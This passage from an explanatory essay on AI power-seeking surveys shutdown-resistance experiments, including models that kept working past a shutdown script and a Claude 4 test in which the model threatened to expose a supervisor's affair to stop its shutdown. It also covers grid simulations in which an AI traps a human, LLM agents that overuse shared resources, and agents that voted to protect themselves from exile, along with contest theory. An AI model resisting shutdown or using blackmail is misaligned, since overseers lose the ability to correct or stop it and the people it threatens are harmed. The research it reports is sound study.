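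The largest experiment that Thorstad discusses tests whether AI systems already act to stay on. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading language models to solve a list of math problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they told the models that the next use of the command would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

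The researchers then told the models in the user's message to allow the shutdown. The rate dropped to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the message gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others.

Thorstad argues that the models may not have understood what the researchers wanted. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to shut themselves down, which was to keep requesting the next task, all resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained that it was going to wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. That ought to have alarmed a model trying to survive, so the result favors confusion over self-preservation as the explanation for the resistance.

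One result fits neither account well. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues found that models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, the hidden standing instructions that take priority over the user's messages, than when it was in the user's message. If the models were obedient but confused, we would expect them to follow the higher-priority instruction more often.

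Even if the models avoided shutdown only to finish the math problems, they were doing what Bostrom's thesis predicts, since staying on was a means to that goal. But this was a weak form of instrumental convergence, because one plain sentence nearly eliminated the behavior in two of the three most persistent models.

Thorstad also recounts a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails. They revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m., and the model threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. The model may have been role-playing, since the setup supplies both a threat and a secret to use against the person making it, as a thriller would, and a model trained on human writing may continue the plot. The threat would still do real damage if the model were connected to a real email account. *The Law of Stop*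 makes the related point that a model's resistance takes effect only when a program acts on what the model writes.

If contrived stories explain much of this behavior, it should be rarer in ordinary settings, and some evidence suggests it is. *The Law of Stop* describes a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the least common misaligned motives, at roughly 16%. That is far below the rates in dilemmas that researchers designed to pressure models.

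All these tests concern whether models try to stay on. They provide no evidence on whether the same models would gather more money, computing power or electricity than their tasks require, which is the behavior that would give the town extra power plants.

### How many AIs have to want more

Thorstad points out that one of the thirteen models caused most of the trouble in the math experiment, and he suggests that the other twelve might count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable if we want to know what AIs are generally like. But the residents of a town that uses all thirteen also have to worry about the exception.

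Suppose ten AIs operate in the town, each with a 20% chance of having an open-ended goal that leads it to seek resources. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one seeks resources is 89%. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough to worry about, and several AIs can together pose a high risk even if each one's risk is much lower. If all ten are copies of the same model, the chance that any of them seeks resources may be only 20%, but if one does, all ten will.

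When the AIs' efforts add up, each AI also needs less ambition. Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires agents whose individual success would disempower humanity. Ten AIs that each want two more power plants don't meet that standard, yet the town would still get twenty plants if nothing stopped them. But some of the AIs must still press for the plants.

The outcome also depends on the AIs that don't seek resources. If two AIs push for two plants each and the other eight are indifferent, the town gets all four. To cancel that push, each of the eight would have to push back by half a plant. They might do so if they cared about the residents or if the plants threatened their own projects, but AIs whose goals have nothing to do with the valley have no reason to protect it. The resource-seekers could also become a majority if competition favors AIs that gather more. And AIs that have gathered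 little money, electricity or influence may have little to resist with, unless people give them more.

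## Power among rivals: does one's gain mean another's loss?

The robot at the fork is the only agent in its world, so its POWER doesn't depend on anyone else. In the town, a power plant is less useful to agent A if agent B can cut the cable, so how much A can achieve depends partly on B.

Political theorists debated this question long before anyone wrote a formula for POWER. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read 2011) traces the idea that one party's gain must be another's loss from Thucydides through Thomas Hobbes to modern theorists of international relations. Hobbes wrote that equal powers destroy one another when they are opposed, so that only the excess of one over the other counts. Yet he defined a man's power as his present means of getting some future good, which doesn't require anyone else to lose. Read argues that the zero-sum view can't explain the mixture of conflict and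 cooperation in democratic politics, and he wants a theory that allows for mutual gains. Those gains can still come at a third party's expense. Machiavelli, as Read interprets him, thought the Senate and people of Rome could gain power together only by conquering someone else.

### What each player could get

Hobbes's definition resembles POWER, which averages an agent's prospects over many possible goals. In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos worked out a version for several players, with Alex Turner, who led the earlier proof about optimal policies, as his mentor. In this model, chance gives each player a goal, and the players know the odds but not necessarily each other's goals. They then choose their actions independently, and each receives a payoff that depends on its own goal and on everyone's actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, once a player knows its goal.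 Given everyone's strategies, the POWER of player *i* is:

POWER(*i*) = the average, over *i*'s possible goals, of *i*'s highest expected payoff against the others' strategies

The formula uses the best action open to player *i*, whatever *i* actually does, so a player can't raise its own POWER by playing better. Its play does affect the other players' POWER.

Matching pennies is the simplest example. Two players each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, the first player wins 1 and the second loses 1, and if they differ, it's the other way round. Each player has only one possible goal, so there is no range of goals to average over.

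If both players choose heads or tails at random with even odds, neither can expect to do better than break even, so both have a POWER of 0. If the first player instead always shows heads while the second still chooses at random, the first player's POWER remains 0, because no choice beats a random opponent on average. But the second player could win every round by showing tails, so its POWER is 1, even though it is only breaking even.

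If the second player switches to tails for good, it wins every time. The first player's POWER then also becomes 1, because it could win every round if it alone switched. The two POWERs sum to 2, although the payoffs still sum to 0.

### Why better play makes power scarcer

Stavrianos proved that in every constant-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to some number *c*, the players' POWERs add up to at least *c*. They add up to exactly *c* only in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

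A player's best action earns at least as much as its actual strategy, so its POWER can't be lower than its expected payoff. The expected payoffs sum to *c*, so the POWERs sum to *c* or more. The sum exceeds *c* by the total that players lose by not playing their best replies. When the first player always shows heads and the second always shows tails, the first player gets −1 but could get +1, which accounts for the whole difference of 2.

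Total POWER falls as players improve, which Stavrianos admits seems odd at first. When a player stops making mistakes, the opponent loses the chance to exploit those mistakes. In a chess game between two beginners, either could win easily by playing perfectly from then on, so both have the power to win. Stavrianos calls the general tendency power-scarcity, and suggests that agents will compete harder for power as they get smarter and miss fewer opportunities.

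The theorem also covers games with more than two players. Suppose the residents and the two AIs compete for the valley's 100 fields, and each side's payoff is the number of fields it gets. The AIs play as well as they can and get 40 fields each. The residents get 20 because they never attend the council hearings, but they would get 60 if they did. The POWERs are then 40, 40 and 60, which sum to 140. If the AIs learn to win the hearings too, the residents' POWER falls to 20 and the sum to 100. The residents still hold 20 fields, but they have lost the chance to win back 40 more.

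The theorem limits how players can divide a total, but not whether they can raise it together. Suppose the council builds a plant that gives each firm 2 units of electricity, and the firms then play matching pennies for 1 unit. At equilibrium, each firm's POWER is 2 instead of 0, even though the second stage is still zero-sum.

Stavrianos also considers players with identical payoffs, and suspects that their POWERs add up to the sum of what each could get in its best case. This holds only if the players coordinate. Suppose two AIs with the same goal each choose a site for half of one plant. Each gets 10 if both choose north, 1 if both choose south, and nothing if they choose different sites. If both have settled on south, neither gains by moving alone, so each has a POWER of 1 rather than 10.

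### A human and an AI on a grid

Most pairs of agents have neither identical nor directly opposed goals. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated two agents with unrelated goals moving around a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. A 3 by 3 grid has 81 joint states, one for each combination of the agents' positions. Each agent's goal assigns every joint state a random reward between 0 and 1.

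The human learns first, finding the best policy for each of many goals while the AI moves at random, as if the AI were part of nature. The researchers then freeze the human's policies and let the AI learn its best response to each one. This order reflects their assumption that a powerful AI will learn so much faster than people that human behavior will be effectively fixed by comparison. Finally, they calculate how well each agent can expect to do from each joint state, averaged over the pairs of goals. For the AI, this is the value of its best response, as in Stavrianos's definition. For the human, it is the value of the frozen policy once the AI has adapted to it.

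They then compare the correlation between the agents' rewards with the correlation between their POWERs across the joint states. A POWER correlation of 1 means that the two agents rank the states the same way, and a negative correlation means that states where one agent has high POWER tend to be states where the other has low POWER.

When the agents had identical goals, both correlations were 1. The human had more POWER when the AI stood in the center of the grid, where it could reach more cells quickly. The human was even slightly better off in a corner with the AI in the center (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI was better at getting what they both wanted.

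When the agents' goals were independent, the reward correlation was 0 but the POWER correlation was about −0.5. The human now had the most POWER when it stood in the center and the AI was stuck in a corner. To find how much agreement would remove this negative correlation, the researchers gave the agents identical goals some of the time and independent goals the rest. The POWER correlation rose to zero when the reward correlation was about 0.2, though that figure depends on this way of mixing goals.

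Unrelated goals lead to opposition even on a grid where the agents can share a cell and never block each other, because each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. Whenever the AI moves, the rewards change for every cell the human can reach. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, so would its POWER, and the POWER correlation over all 81 states would have been exactly zero.

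The experiment supports only the claim that unrelated goals lead to conflict when both agents care about the same part of the world. The makers of A and B do, but an AI that counts sand on Boracay might not affect a farmer in Norway at all, at least until it wants Norwegian electricity for its computers.

### When one agent can block the other

Harris and simonsdsuo also tried a larger maze with 31 open cells, again with independent goals. They varied the agents' patience, γ, and whether both could occupy the same cell.

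| Patience (γ) | Can the agents share a cell? | POWER correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | −0.54 |
| 0.1 | No | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | Yes | −0.32 |
| 0.99 | No | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share a cell weakened the opposition between impatient agents and strengthened it between patient ones. Impatient agents care mostly about their next move, and two agents side by side in a corridor block each other, so both preferred to keep apart. Patient agents also lost moves this way, but the AI could now stand at the mouth of a dead-end corridor and keep the human inside. The AI's POWER was highest exactly when the human stood in the cells where the AI could trap it. The researchers saw signs of this option appear rather suddenly, somewhere above a γ of 0.9.

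Patience alone did not make the agents more opposed. Harris had found that a single patient agent's POWER is concentrated in a few central cells, and suggested that several agents might compete for them. But when the agents could share cells, the patient pair was less opposed than the impatient pair (−0.32 versus −0.54).

The opposition was also one-sided. The human lost when the AI had more options, but as long as the agents could share a cell, the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was, and the AI gained little from the human having fewer options. Tarsney asks when an agent that seeks power will also seek to disempower others, and leaves the question open. The maze is one small example, in which the AI had a reason to confine the human once it could get something by blocking the way.

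### How far the experiments reach

Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs based on a few examples, not a systematic study. Both agents always know where the other is, and the AI learns against the human's exact policy. They can't negotiate, so the human can't offer the AI anything in return for being let out of the corridor. Turner, who hosts Stavrianos's post on his website, has added a warning that it's a mistake to treat reward functions as an AI's goals, since in training rewards mostly adjust the AI's behavior. The same caution applies to the grid, where a random reward function stands in for each agent's goal. POWER measures what an agent could achieve, not what it will try to do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* finds the same gap in arguments from single-agent theorems.

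Some models make one agent dominate by construction. This is their most important limit when applied to rival AIs, because a rival would adapt while the other agent learned to trap it. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) let both agents adapt. The agents have no final goals and only maximize empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. In a simulation of two agents joined by a tendon, one came to dominate when their strengths were unequal, but they cooperated when their strengths were similar.

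That is some reason, though a weak one, to think the grid experiments overstate how opposed two equally matched AIs would be. It is weak because two bodies tied together may have more to gain from cooperating than two firms do. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, the same drive split the group into two bands heading in opposite directions.

### Rivals and bystanders

These results are partly good news for the optimists. If agent A does better when agent B has fewer options, A has a reason to hold B back even if neither AI cares about the residents. The AIs are rivals because they share the instrumental ends that worry the pessimists.

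But the residents compete for the same things, and the theorem suggests that they would be the easier target. When two AIs both play well against each other, neither can gain much by changing its strategy toward the other. Any remaining gains come from players who make mistakes, and people who learn more slowly than the AIs will probably make more mistakes. Even if agent A keeps agent B in check, the field that A can most easily acquire may belong to a farmer.

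An AI can also reduce people's options without trying to. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained a simulated assistant to help one user on a 5-by-5 grid that also contained a bystander. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. In 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and training objective, the bystander had less influence over its own future than it did with an assistant that acted at random.

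The most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, had both the highest and lowest rates of disempowerment. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when its objective was to infer the user's goal and help with it, but in only 27% when its objective was to increase the user's influence. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the influence-increasing one already expected them. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box, but it learned not to because the user never needed to go there.

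Yang and colleagues then tried giving the bystander's influence the same weight as the user's. In the 106 layouts where the assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the users earned significantly less reward. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which would be much harder in a town than on a grid with one bystander.

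## Overuse of a shared environment

In the grid experiments, one agent held another back by standing in its way. Agents can also hold each other back by using up something they both need, even if neither intends harm.

Suppose both firms in the town cool their machines with water from the same lake and pump it back warm. The more water they use, the warmer the lake gets and the less heat each unit carries away. If the users take X units a day in total, each unit keeps 100 − X machines running, so a user that takes x units runs x(100 − X) machines.

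If agent A has the lake to itself, it does best by taking 50 units, which runs 50 × 50 = 2,500 machines. One more unit would run 49 machines, but each of the other 50 units would run one fewer.

Now suppose that agents A and B take 25 units each and run 1,250 machines each. If A takes one more, the extra unit again runs 49 machines and the other 50 units lose one machine each. But 25 of the lost machines belong to B, so A gains 24 machines and takes the extra unit, although the two together lose one. If ten users take 5 units each, a user that takes one more gains 44 machines and the other nine lose 45 in total. Each user keeps all the machines its extra unit runs but bears only part of the resulting loss, and that part shrinks as the number of users grows.

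The users stop only when none can gain by taking more. If the others take Y units in total, a user does best by taking half of what is left, (100 − Y)/2. When all *n* users do this, each takes 100/(*n* + 1).

| Users | Each takes | Total taken | Machines running in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 2,222 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 826 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99.0 | 98 |

With 100 users, the lake is almost as warm as it can get and almost nobody benefits, even if the users waste no effort fighting over it.

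*The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) applied this reasoning to fishing. Gordon argued that most of what people call depletion happens because the sea yields no economic rent, the surplus that a single owner could earn by limiting the catch. Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which each herdsman on an open pasture keeps the whole profit from an extra animal but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that Hardin credited lectures from the 1830s but did not mention Gordon. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay conceptually flawed. Hardin blamed free choice in a world of limited capacity and favored coercive policies, while Gordon and other economists had already studied the problem as one of property rights.

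### What the users want

The lake model leaves out what the machines make. If agent B switched from its product to cancer research, or to something that undid all of agent A's work, the two agents would still take 67 units. The model assumes only that each user wants to run more machines and doesn't care what the others lose. An AI with a limited goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, might stop early, but agents A and B would not.

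Final goals do matter when they concern the other users, and greater hostility makes the overuse worse. If each AI counts two machines lost by its rival as equal to one machine gained for itself, each takes 40 units and together they run only 1,600 machines. If each counts one machine lost by its rival as equal to one gained for itself, each takes 50 units and no machines run. Only users who count the others' losses as their own would limit their combined use to 50 units.

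The residents also depend on the lake. Suppose they take 10 units of water a day for their refrigerators and air conditioners, whatever the AIs do. That water runs 900 appliances with no AIs, 450 with one, 300 with two and 82 with ten. In a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, competing machines similarly exhaust what people need. On this point the residents would be better off with one AI than with several, because a single AI at least bears all the harm that its overuse does to AIs, instead of sharing it with rivals.

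The residents can't do much for the lake by using less. If they gave up all 10 of their units, ten AIs would take most of that water, and total use would fall by less than one unit.

### When the resource has to regrow

A lake warmed by use cools again when the use stops, but a fish population may not recover from overfishing. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two participants whose catches change the stock they both rely on. In the model, each takes account of what the other will do but reacts only to the number of fish left, not to the other's past behavior.

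We can use a simplified version to see when the stock collapses. Suppose the fish left in the water double every year. Each user gets the same benefit from every doubling of its catch and, with patience γ, values a benefit next year at γ times the same benefit this year. Each user then does best by taking 1 − γ parts of the stock for every γ parts that remain after everyone has fished. If γ is 0.6, each user takes two fish for every three left in the water.

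A user fishing alone takes 40% of the stock and leaves 60%, which doubles to 120% of the original, so the stock grows. Two users together take 57% and leave 43%, which doubles to only 86%. The stock then shrinks by about a seventh each year, and about a fifth of it remains after ten years. With *n* users, the stock shrinks toward zero whenever γ is below *n*/(*n* + 1), so preserving it requires a γ of at least 2/3 for two users and 10/11 for ten.

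An AI that makes as much of product A as it can over many years may be very patient, but competition can make it act impatiently. If a rival has a 10% chance of replacing it each year, an AI that cares equally about all years should count next year's catch at only 0.9 times this year's. That weight is too low for ten users to preserve a stock they share.

The assumption that users ignore past behavior rules out punishment. A later paper with the same title, *The Great Fish War* (1982), examines whether users who meet repeatedly could enforce cooperation by threatening to retaliate. Users could also form groups that fish as one, a case that *Fish Wars* considers for any number of countries. Ten users in two such groups would need a γ of only 2/3.

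### Which resources AI systems share

AI systems draw on the same power, water, chips, radio spectrum and network capacity, but the commons model doesn't fit all of these equally well. A company that wants more chips has to pay for them. It may leave its competitors short, but it doesn't damage a stock of chips that everyone depends on.

The model applies only partly to electricity use. If the 93 large AI data centers in TechRadar's report ran at their full 17 gigawatts all year, they would use about 149 terawatt-hours, or half a percent of the electricity the world used in 2025. Companies pay for that electricity, which gives them a reason to limit their use. The model does apply to costs they don't pay, such as pollution from the power plants or any grid upgrades that other customers fund.

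The model fits water better where several users pump from the same underground source and each pays only for its own pumping. It fits radio spectrum where anyone may transmit, as with Wi-Fi, because each device adds interference for the others. It fits less well where a company holds an exclusive license to a frequency, because the company itself bears the consequences of crowding it.

AI systems have already overused network capacity. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions crawlers that were competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites. They sent so many requests that some sites went down, as if under attack. The companies got the data, while the sites and their users suffered the outages. The outages were accidental and small in scale, but the companies had the same incentives as the lake users.

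### Language models on a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a similar problem in a simulation called GovSim, where five copies of one model share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the copies choose their catches privately, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so each copy can safely catch 10 tons a month when the lake is full. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. The paper also includes versions with a shared pasture and a polluted river.

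A group survives if the resource lasts for 12 months. Groups of GPT-4o agents did best, surviving in 53% of runs, and Claude 3 Opus groups survived in 47%. With most models, the group never survived, and with several it destroyed the resource in the first month. When the researchers added a selfish newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource about 22% more than agents that could.

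These models are old by now, and some of their trouble was probably with arithmetic. When the researchers told the agents how large a catch would shrink the stock if everyone took that much, groups lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues meant this to make the agents ask "What if everybody does that?", a test of whether an action is moral. But the wording, which *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) also describes, included the safe limit, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from moral reasoning and how much from being given the answer.

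A newer experiment, *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), examined when the overuse begins. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each copy had to keep its own electricity running and couldn't communicate with the others. The instructions warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but didn't tell the copies to protect it.

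All three models preserved the reserve when demand was at or below the maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. Over 90% of the resulting shortage came in the second half of the run, so the agents were mostly harming their own future supply. More reasoning helped Gemini a lot but made no significant difference to the other two models.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what self-interested users would do if they planned ahead. Users with a discount factor (γ) of 0.95 preserved the reserve, while those with a γ of 0.90 drained it, much as the models did, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The models behaved like impatient users, though the researchers note that poor planning or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behavior.

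Larger groups of users also did worse, as the lake model predicts. Willis and colleagues asked three models to write selfish or public-spirited strategies for using a shared resource, then turn them into code. They simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. On a scale from the worst possible total earnings (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four reached 91%, while groups of 64 reached only 15%. Some of the small groups happened to consist entirely of public-spirited agents, which earned enough that others copied them. In the large groups, 81% of users ended up selfish.

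An agent could avoid the problem by doing what it would want every user to do. On the lake, each of *n* users would then take 50/*n* units, for a total of 50 regardless of the number of users. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) built a learning algorithm on this idea in *Kant-Q*. They tested it in GovSim's fishery with up to 200 simple learning programs, which sustained the stock with equal catches. The researchers recommend the algorithm for copies of the same AI system, which face identical situations when they meet.

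Rival AIs are in a harder position because one can gain from the other's restraint. If agent B takes only 25 units, agent A can run 1,406 machines by taking 37.5 units, but only 1,250 by also taking 25. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their method is vulnerable to users who exploit it.

### When users govern a commons themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that overuse isn't inevitable, drawing on field studies of fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she described Törbel, a Swiss village that had managed its common pasture for centuries. Villagers could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Ostrom identified eight conditions typical of commons that lasted, and rival AIs would meet some of them more easily than others.

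A lasting commons has clear boundaries and a clear set of permitted users. These would be easy to establish for AIs that draw water from a lake through a few large pumps, but harder on a computer network, where an AI can copy itself and each copy becomes a new user, unless people adopted something like the registered identities that Brin proposes.

The rules also suit local conditions, and most of the people who have to follow them can help change them. Capable AIs could probably measure a lake and predict its recovery better than villagers. They could also write the rules among themselves, but nothing guarantees that residents would have a say.

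Ostrom found that the users, or people who answered to them, kept watch and punished a first offense lightly and later ones more severely. Rival AIs have good reason to watch each other, because each loses when the other takes too much, but light punishments suit them less well. A small fine works in a village because the offender expects to live among the same neighbors for decades. An AI that expects to defeat its rival within a year has little reason to care about the fine, and the rival may not want to wait for a second offense.

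Users of lasting commons also had easy ways to settle disputes, and their governments let them make their own rules. An AI might not trust a judge whom its rival could bribe or hack, and if two firms agreed to limit their use of the lake, competition authorities might treat the agreement as a cartel. Ostrom's last condition is that large commons need smaller groups that manage their own part within a wider organization. The AIs could copy this arrangement from power grids, where local networks already operate within regional ones.

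*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested self-government on a version of GovSim's fishery. Five agents, all copies of one model, could propose laws as short computer programs. Software tested each law and showed the agents its effects before they voted, and it enforced any law that won a majority. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round, and any agent that couldn't cover this from its catch or savings had to leave permanently.

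When the lake could feed everyone, five-agent groups drawn from eight different models got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75% of runs if they could make laws, and in 52.5% if they couldn't. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple tests. When the lake shrank until it couldn't feed all five agents, the success rate was 2.5% with laws and 0% without. Giving the group a treasury of 100 units raised its success rate to 27.5%, mostly by letting all five agents survive. Letting the agents reason for longer raised it by the same amount, but every one of those successes involved removing members.

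The agents often proposed exiling someone but seldom agreed to it. Laws that would immediately remove a named agent made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these laws passed. In a separate test, a law that removed an agent won 8% of votes when the preview named the agent, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. The agents also protected themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, approved its own exile laws 85% of the time when they removed another agent and 3% of the time when they removed Qwen itself.

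That reluctance to remove a named member is mildly encouraging, but the members of this commons all had a vote, and the residents of a town might not. Suppose the two AIs on the lake cooperate and use it as a single user would. With the residents still taking 10 units, the AIs take 45 and run 2,025 machines. Because the AIs manage the lake well, the residents run 450 appliances instead of the 300 they ran when the AIs competed. But the AIs could run 2,500 machines if they shut the residents out.

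Ostrom's conditions for managing a commons wouldn't prevent AIs from shutting people out of it. One condition is clear boundaries on who may use the commons, but those boundaries can be unfair. In 1483, Törbel barred outsiders who bought land in the village from using its common pasture. AIs that kept good records, watched the shore and punished intruders could keep a lake healthy for centuries without letting the residents have any of the water.

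## Arms races and wasted effort

The AIs on the lake at least used the water they took to run machines, but rivals also use resources only to beat each other. Suppose the town council will award a single contract for the output of a new power plant, and agents A and B each hire lawyers, commission studies and buy advertisements to win it. The lawyers' time is used up whichever agent wins.

Economists call this a contest. Corchón's *The theory of contests* contrasts contests with trade. In a contest, the parties fight over who will own something, for example by buying weapons, hiring lawyers or bribing judges. Corchón credits Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger with founding the field.

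In Tullock's 1980 model, rivals compete for a prize they value equally, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose two AIs, A and B, compete for a contract worth 100. If both spend 10, each wins half the time and can expect 50 − 10 = 40. If A spends 11 instead, its chance rises to 11 in 21 and it can expect 41.4. B has the same incentive, so both have reason to keep raising their spending until each spends 25.

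To find that stopping point for any number of rivals, let *x* be one rival's effort and X the total. The rival expects V*x*/X − *x*. A little more effort brings in V(X − *x*)/X² per unit and costs 1 per unit, so the rival stops where the two are equal. If all *n* rivals spend the same amount, X is *nx*, and the condition gives:

each spends (n − 1)V/n², and together they spend (n − 1)V/n

| Rivals | Each spends | Together they spend | Each can expect to gain |
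|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

The two AIs' efforts cancel out, leaving each with the same even chance of winning that a coin toss would have given it, but the resources they use add up. As on the lake, each AI ignores the harm it does to others, since each unit of A's effort lowers B's chance. If the effort takes the form of steel, land and server time, the residents lose the use of 50 units of those things, and one of the AIs gets the power plant anyway.

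### When the contest costs less, or more

The result depends on how decisive effort is. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the general formula, in which a rival's chance of winning depends on its effort raised to a power τ. When τ is 0, effort makes no difference and the prize is awarded by lottery. In Tullock's basic case, τ is 1. Together, *n* rivals spend τ(*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, up to its full value. For a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 in total if τ is one half and all 100 if τ is 2. Ten rivals spend the full 100 once τ passes about 1.1.

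Unequal rivals spend less than evenly matched ones, because the weaker rival is unlikely to win and the stronger one faces little threat. Suppose a unit of effort costs B nine times as much as it costs A. In equilibrium, A wins 90% of the time and each spends 9, for a total of 18.

A cap on effort can also save a great deal. If the council limits both of the original, equal AIs to 10 units, they spend 20 in total instead of 50, and each expects to gain 40 instead of 25. Someone has to enforce the limit, though, because if A expects B to keep to 10, A does best by spending 21.6, which raises its expected gain to about 47. When the rivals are unequal, a cap can increase total spending. If both are limited to 5 units of effort in the lopsided contest, only A has to cut back. B then has a better chance of winning, so it raises its spending from 9 to 22, and the total rises from 18 to 27.

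Timing also affects how much rivals spend in total. If they move one after another and each sees what the earlier ones spent, a few of them will together spend almost the whole value of the prize, according to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018). For contests fought over many rounds, like a best-of-seven series, *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals never spend the prize's whole value if the contest can end after a finite number of rounds. The proven limit on their spending gets closer to that value as the shortest possible contest gets longer.

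In Tullock's model, contestants together spend the same fraction of the prize whether it is small or large. That changes when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) gives an example in which the cost rises with the square of effort, and doubling the prize quadruples the spending. Once the prizes are large enough, the contestants together spend more than the prizes are worth, although contestants who could drop out for free would be unlikely to stay for long.

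These totals overstate waste when the effort benefits someone. A bribe moves money from an AI to an official without destroying it. If agent A insulates residents' houses to win the council's favor, the houses stay warm even if B gets the contract. If 60% of what the rivals spend comes back as a benefit to someone, a contest in which they spend 50 wastes only 20.

### A race measured in microseconds

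Researchers can observe contests between stock traders almost message by message. When a trader offers to sell a share, the offer stays open at the exchange. If news such as a jump in the price of stock futures in Chicago makes the offer too cheap, other firms race to accept it before the trader can cancel. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so even if every firm sees the news at the same instant, it processes one firm's message first.

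*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. Earlier researchers had seen only successful orders, but these records also include rejected ones, which show who lost the races to trade.

Each of the 100 largest stocks had about 537 races a day, roughly one a minute, and these races made up about 22% of trading in those stocks. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races, small random delays inside the exchange let a message that had arrived slightly later win. An average race was worth only about £2, but the races added up to about £60 million a year in the UK. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate to about $5 billion a year in stock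 markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

That figure is the prize, and the study didn't measure what firms spend to win it. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. If six equal rivals competed for $5 billion in Tullock's basic contest, they would spend about $4.2 billion. Unequal firms would spend less, but speed races are more decisive than Tullock's basic contest because the fastest firm almost always wins, and that pushes spending up. Chicago Booth Review (2013) describes a cable between Chicago and New York that reportedly cost its owner $300 million. It cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, an advantage that lasts only until competitors find something equally fast.

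Traders who expect to lose some of these races charge everyone a little more, so people outside the races pay for the winners' profits. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, but they think the cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about. Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose that exchanges collect orders over short intervals, such as a tenth of a second, and settle them together at one price. A lead of 5 microseconds would then rarely matter, and firms would have to compete on price.

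### A race measured in electricity

Bitcoin mining is close to a pure Tullock contest. Computers race to solve a puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the total computing power. Adding computers doesn't produce more coins for long, because the network then makes the puzzle harder.

The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, by Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues, estimated that miners were using 138 terawatt-hours a year by June 2024, about 0.54% of the world's electricity. That was 17% more than a year earlier, even though the machines had become 24% more efficient. The contest model explains why the better machines didn't save electricity. Every miner got them, so nobody's chance of winning improved, and it was still worth spending about as much as before to win the same prize. At miners' median reported price of $45 per megawatt-hour,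 the year's electricity cost roughly $6 billion.

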